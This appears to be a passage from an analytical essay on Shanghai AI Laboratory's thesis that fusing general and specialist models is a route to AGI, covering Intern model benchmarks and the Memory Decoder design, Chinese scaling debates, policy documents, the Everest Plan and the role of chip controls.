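According to *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026), asking a model for a short answer to a long biological sequence encourages it to memorise links between the two without learning the biology that connects them. Such a model can predict well but still explain poorly why a mutation matters.

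The laboratory's lead over Google's model on SciReasoner shrank from 41 points in March to under four in August 2026. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Intern-S2-Preview team, 2026) reported 63.97 for the laboratory's new model, 61.15 for GPT-5.5 and 60.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven outside models scored at least 45, whereas none had exceeded 16 in March. Better models may explain some of the rise, but on the biology test Gemini had improved only from 12.0 to 13.87. More likely, the laboratory changed how it ran or marked SciReasoner, in which case the March figures greatly understated what general models could do.

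None of these scores compares the models with human experts, so they can't show that a model has reached the 90th percentile that defines a specialized generalist. ResearchClawBench is closer to real research. An agent receives the data and background literature for a published study, but not the study itself, and must write its own report. Intern-S2-Preview has a large lead in predicting molecular properties, but it scored 18.44 on this test, behind Claude Opus 4.8 (21.74) and GLM-5.2 (23.35).

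### A memory beside the model

Intern-S2-Preview has a more original answer to the problem of forgetting. Its Memory Decoder adds knowledge of a field without changing the main model. The main model's 397 billion parameters stay frozen, and a separate model with 4 billion parameters, trained on biology, runs beside it. Both read the same text, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. A small router then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

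p(final) = (1 − λ) × p(main) + λ × p(memory)

Suppose the question is whether a stretch of DNA contains a promoter, the region where a cell begins copying a gene. The main model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the memory gives it 0.9. If the router sets λ at 0.6, the final probability is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70, so the more likely answer changes from no to yes. For a question about tax law, λ should be close to 0, which leaves the main model's answer almost unchanged.

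To train the memory, the team first builds a store of positions in the biology answers, each with the token that came next. The stored positions most similar to a given position show which tokens tend to follow it. The small model learns to reproduce those tendencies along with the correct answers, so it can then work without the store. The router's training pushes λ up on biology examples and down on general ones.

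The memory raised the average on the 21 biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32. Fourteen scores rose and seven fell. All six RNA tasks improved, but four of the five protein tasks got worse. The Intern-S2-Preview team report that results on six tests outside the biology set stayed close to the main model's. The memory is a promising way to add expertise without losing breadth, although the main model already performed well on these tasks. A stronger test would add a field absent from the main model's training and compare the memory with ordinary further training on the same data.

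Memory Decoder is an optional extra. The main model combines skills by distillation, as the 2024 design proposed. The team trained two expert models from the same starting point, one in reasoning and one in using tools over long tasks, and taught a single student model from both. The student generates an answer, and the relevant teacher scores each token by how much more probability it assigns to that token than the student does.

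The team also considered training separate teachers for many narrow fields. In a preliminary evaluation, these took a lot of resources and added little benefit, though the team gives no figures. This weakens the case for reaching AGI by adding expert fields one at a time, but less so if the broad reasoning teacher had already learned those fields, since little would have been left to add.

The Evolution layer so far exists mainly in software. Intern-S2-Preview learned partly from tasks that another system generates automatically. That system builds a computer environment, sets a goal, writes a program to check the outcome, and uses the agents' failures to decide what to generate next. This feedback loop works, but its feedback comes from programs rather than experiments.

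### How much scale?

The Intern-S1-Pro team call scaling up a scientific model "imperative", although Zhou presents expertise as a shortcut past ordinary scaling. They argue that science has many fields, each with its own notation and ways of reasoning, and that one model must be large enough to cover them all. They compare this to machine translation, where a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times the size of one for a single pair.

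The two positions are partly compatible, since Zhou's plan starts from a scaled-up model. Intern-S1-Pro's extra parameters also add storage without adding computation per token, as it uses 22 billion parameters for each token, compared with Intern-S1's 28 billion. But if every new field requires more parameters, a model that covers most fields will be enormous, and building it will look much like ordinary scaling. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had hoped that combining models would avoid this and bring predictable gains of its own.

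The laboratory's next model supports the thesis more than the word "imperative" suggests, because its improvement did not come from a larger total size. Intern-S2-Preview has less than half of Intern-S1-Pro's parameters, yet it averages 56.92 on the biology tasks without the memory, against 52.45 for the larger model. It also does better than Intern-S1-Pro on seven of the nine tasks the team used to compare how well the two interpret scientific measurements over time.

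Intern-S2-Preview is the same size as Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5-397B and was probably built from it. It scores higher than Qwen on 10 of 11 general tests and averages 56.92 in biology, compared with Qwen's 4.49. If Qwen was the starting point, these gains came from the laboratory's training and would be the laboratory's best evidence that a model can gain specialist skill and keep its breadth. It would also mean that Alibaba had already done much of the scaling.

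*Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes the newest model, which is smaller again. It is a general-purpose model with 320 billion parameters and several ready-made specialists attached, including ESM-2 for proteins and DNABERT-2 for DNA. Each specialist processes its own kind of sequence, and a small connecting network converts the output into a form the main model can use. This is a more literal integration of generalist and specialist than training one huge model on everything. However, the tests on which the model ranks first include office documents, spreadsheets and machine-learning experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether the attached specialists make it better at science.

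## How has the thesis been received in China's AI strategy debates?

With his thesis, Zhou joined a debate that had been going on in China since ChatGPT's success. Some developers wanted to keep improving general models. Others thought these models were too expensive and lacked depth in any one profession, and proposed smaller models, each trained on data from a single industry. A few researchers, most prominently Zhu Songchun in Beijing, thought AGI needed a different kind of system.

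### Why build a second model?

Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, places his company in the general-model camp. In Geopolitechs' translated interview, *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he asks why anyone with specialised data wouldn't simply add it to a general model's training data. He says the general model then often outperforms the specialist, and that people increasingly see separate specialist models as "something of a false proposition".

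Zhang's argument assumes that data owners will share their data. A hospital or a chipmaker often won't, and until the general model is trained on that data, a specialist model can stay well ahead of it, as the laboratory's small biology model did with Gemini 3 Pro. The argument also does little to undermine Zhou's thesis, because the laboratory built Intern-S1-Pro the way Zhang recommends, by mixing scientific data into the training of a general model. Zhang would presumably call the result a general model and see no need for another name.

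The general-model camp also looks beyond model size. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said the company would "probably keep scaling", according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). But he distinguished adding data to known methods from "scaling the unknown", by which he meant looking for new paradigms. His examples included lasting memory and the ability to keep learning.

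At the same summit, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, focused on efficiency. His team had doubled what a model learns from each token of training text and developed a design that runs long tasks six to ten times faster. These improvements address two of Zhou's complaints about scaling, the limited supply of text and the rising cost, without requiring the model to specialise in any field. Zhang Peng says that people's worries about bottlenecks have moved from algorithms to data, then to computing power, and now back to algorithms. If he is right, the data shortage that Zhou and his co-authors stressed in 2024 was temporary and a weak reason to change approach.

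### "Small data, big tasks"

Zhu Songchun returned to China in 2020, after 28 years in the United States, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In the institute's brochure, he and his colleagues contrast their approach with models that depend on huge amounts of data and computing power. Their slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据、大任务), and they want an AI that is driven by values instead of data. Their design has one system for the agent's values and another for how the world and society work. The values come first, so the agent can set its own tasks without a prompt.

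The institute's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl. Zhu explains in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that she began in a small room with toys on a table. His team later gave her an apartment, a family and a town, with harder problems at each stage. Zhu also says that most people at companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the word to raise money, which he calls the "wrong direction".

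The institute says Tong Tong has reached the level of a five- or six-year-old and learns more efficiently than large data-driven models, but this is weak evidence because the institute designed both the grading scale and the test platform. Language models have meanwhile reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, which makes them harder to dismiss as a dead end. However, an olympiad doesn't test the ability Zhu cares about most, which is a system's ability to decide for itself what needs doing.

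Zhou agrees with Zhu that scaling alone is not enough and that AGI must learn autonomously. Unlike Zhu, he keeps the language model as his starting point. That puts him close to Zhipu in practice, although he gives expert skill a larger role. At the China Development Forum in March 2026, he described the choice between general and specialised paths as a "binary opposition" that the field was leaving behind. GMT8 Press's report of the speech lists four recommendations:

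- strengthen the basic large models, which he called the core of competitiveness in AI, and develop professional skills along with them;
- build large industrial clusters to make AI cheaper to use;
- keep policy and markets open to new technology;
- improve governance so that safety keeps pace with the technology.

This advice is easy to accept because a government that follows it doesn't have to give up either general or specialised models. It is less helpful to an official with a fixed budget, who still has to decide how much to spend on each.

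### What officials wrote

Zhou's phrase, 通专融合, does not appear in three of the main policy documents issued since his 2024 speech: Shanghai's AI plan, the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions and the industry ministry's manufacturing plan. It is also absent from the AI chapters of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), though all four documents contain something related.

| Document | Wording | In English |
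|---|---|---|
| Shanghai's AI plan, December 2024 | 加速通用和专用大模型融合创新 | Speed up innovation that fuses general and specialised large models |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | 支持多路径技术探索 | Support the exploration of multiple technical paths |
| Manufacturing plan, January 2026 | 鼓励大小模型协同创新 | Encourage large and small models to innovate together |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 推动通用大模型和行业专用模型同步发展 | Develop general large models and industry-specific models in parallel |

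Shanghai's wording is the closest, since it contains every character of Zhou's phrase. The city published its plan five months after he spoke at a conference there, and his laboratory is in Shanghai, so officials may have borrowed from him. However, the plan doesn't credit him, and it has a different purpose. The city wants foundation models at one level, industry models for fields such as finance and medicine at the next, and applications on top. These are separate products for separate customers, whereas Zhou wants one system that becomes expert in more and more fields.

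The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is similar. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is among the bodies behind it. The plan calls for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general models by 2027, along with models for each industry and small models for narrow jobs. An appendix on particular industries even uses 融合 (fusion) for the combination of large and small models in oil and chemicals. The plan advises factories to start by writing better prompts and letting a general model look things up in company documents, and only then to try retraining some or all of its parameters.

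In its "AI Plus" opinions, the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, asks for faster development of large scientific models, which suits Shanghai AI Laboratory very well. It doesn't choose a route to AGI, and the Chinese text never uses the term. The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only to call for exploring ways to develop it. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese officials are generally cautious about the concept and discuss it much less than Americans do.

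The documents show official support for using general and specialised models together. Many people in China hold that view independently of Zhou, and it doesn't require any belief about how to reach AGI. The phrase "multiple technical paths" could also include Zhipu's approach and Zhu's.

### The Everest Plan

The laboratory has committed more resources to the idea. On 29 March 2026 it announced the three-part "AGI for Science Everest Plan" (Li and Xu, 2026, *上海AI实验室发布“AGI4S珠穆朗玛计划”*, Science and Technology Daily).

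The first part is shared infrastructure for scientists: computing power, a scientific database called Sciverse, automated experiments and the Intern models. Zhou's phrase does appear here, in a description of the Intern models as offering leading 通专融合 capability. The second part brings in research institutes and companies to contribute data and computing power and work on real scientific problems. The third, the Climbers' Programme, supports projects from early idea to industrial use, with project managers and funding routes at laboratory, city and national level.

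The Climbers' Programme began in January 2025 and received more than 500 applications from around the world. Li and Xu write that several projects have proved their value in real settings, but they don't name those projects or say how many applications were accepted, so it is hard to tell how well the programme works.

In July the laboratory released a discovery platform called Intern Duanyan (书生·端砚), named after a kind of inkstone. Zhou presented it to Fan and Jiang as the plan's core product, which takes a researcher from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. The platform is the part of the plan most relevant to his thesis, because it could speed up feedback from experiments. The rest of the plan would be useful to scientists whether or not expert skill is a shortcut to AGI.

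### Whose boat is it?

In 2024 Zhou recommended the integration of generalist and specialist as the best route to AGI. By the forum in March 2026, he was presenting it as the first of three trends in AI, along with a move from answering questions to completing tasks and the use of scientific discovery as the ultimate test of intelligence. Calling it a trend is a weaker claim, because an industry can move in a direction for commercial reasons unrelated to AGI.

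The July version is about business, and compares the general model to water and the company to a boat. For example, a hospital could connect a general model to its own patient records and procedures, then switch to a better model when one comes out and keep everything it has built. Zhou expects such arrangements, which leave the company in control, to allow much wider commercial use.

This is sensible advice, but it can work against the 2024 argument. Zhou's shortcut to AGI depends on a feedback loop from expert work to the next model. If the hospital keeps its records and its doctors' corrections to itself, the general model learns nothing from them. A million companies could combine general models with private expertise this way without bringing AGI any closer. The loop would work only if they shared some of what they learned, but they would then lose some of the control Zhou promises them.

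He also told Fan and Jiang that the adoption of AI resembles that of steam power. Textile mills at first replaced the water wheel with a steam engine but stayed beside their rivers in the mountains, so they gained little. The large gains came when owners moved to ports and cities and reorganised production. Zhou thinks companies using AI are still at the first stage. The comparison explains why good models may take years to raise productivity, but it gives no reason to expect AGI sooner from specialised generalists than from general models.

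### Few named critics

Most discussion that names the thesis comes from Zhou, his laboratory and journalists covering his speeches. Zheng's 2024 article and the 2026 conference reports repeat his arguments and figures without testing them. Even the report on the Everest Plan isn't fully independent in form, because Xu is bylined as a "correspondent" (通讯员), a label Chinese newspapers give to outside contributors, who often come from the organisation in the story.

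Named criticism of the thesis is scarce, as is endorsement from scientists outside the laboratory. Zhang Peng objects to separate industry models, and Zhu to data-driven AI in general. Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, uses language close to Zhou's to discuss national strategy. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, Lu (2026) contrasts an American approach centred on models with a Chinese one centred on applications, and thinks the two may converge. This view does not depend on whether Zhou is right about AGI.

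The lack of criticism is weak evidence of agreement, because the modest form of the thesis describes what most developers already do, so few of them have reason to object. They would have more to dispute in the ambitious form, but Zhou has emphasized it less in his recent statements to industry.

### Is it about chips?

The thesis's appeal may stem from American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese laboratories can't match American spending on ever larger models, an approach meant to do more with less computing power would be attractive.

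Chinese AI developers are short of computing power. At the January summit, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much. He said American companies put a great deal of theirs into research on the next generation, while his team used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, named software and chip production, especially the lithography machines that print the circuits, as main bottlenecks. Lin also thought scarcity could be useful, since it forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together, which a richer company has little incentive to do.

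None of this connects the chip shortage to Zhou's thesis. ChinaTalk's speakers work under the same restrictions, and the responses they describe are more efficient training, better use of hardware and continued scaling. The shortage gives every Chinese developer a reason to save compute, but they can do that without specialising.

Zhou's own statements don't support the explanation either. In 2024 he complained about the energy and data that scaling required, but in July 2026 he told Fan and Jiang that China's computing costs, efficient research and many uses for AI favoured rapid growth. This doesn't rule the motive out, because a laboratory director at a national institute might prefer not to dwell on a shortage in public. However, his laboratory has also trained a trillion-parameter model and called scaling up "imperative", which would be odd if it were trying to avoid large amounts of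 computation.

Similar ideas have appeared where chips were easier to get. LeCun's group argues for specialisation on theoretical grounds, and Belova and colleagues do so largely because of energy costs. Zhu founded his institute, which favours small data, two years before the main American chip export controls of October 2022.

The State Council gives a simpler explanation for official interest in specialised models near the start of its opinions, where it lists China's advantages as abundant data, a complete industrial system and a wide range of places to apply AI. A country with so many factories would have good reason to want models suited to industry even if it had all the chips it could use. The government is still pursuing scale as well. In the same document, the State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.
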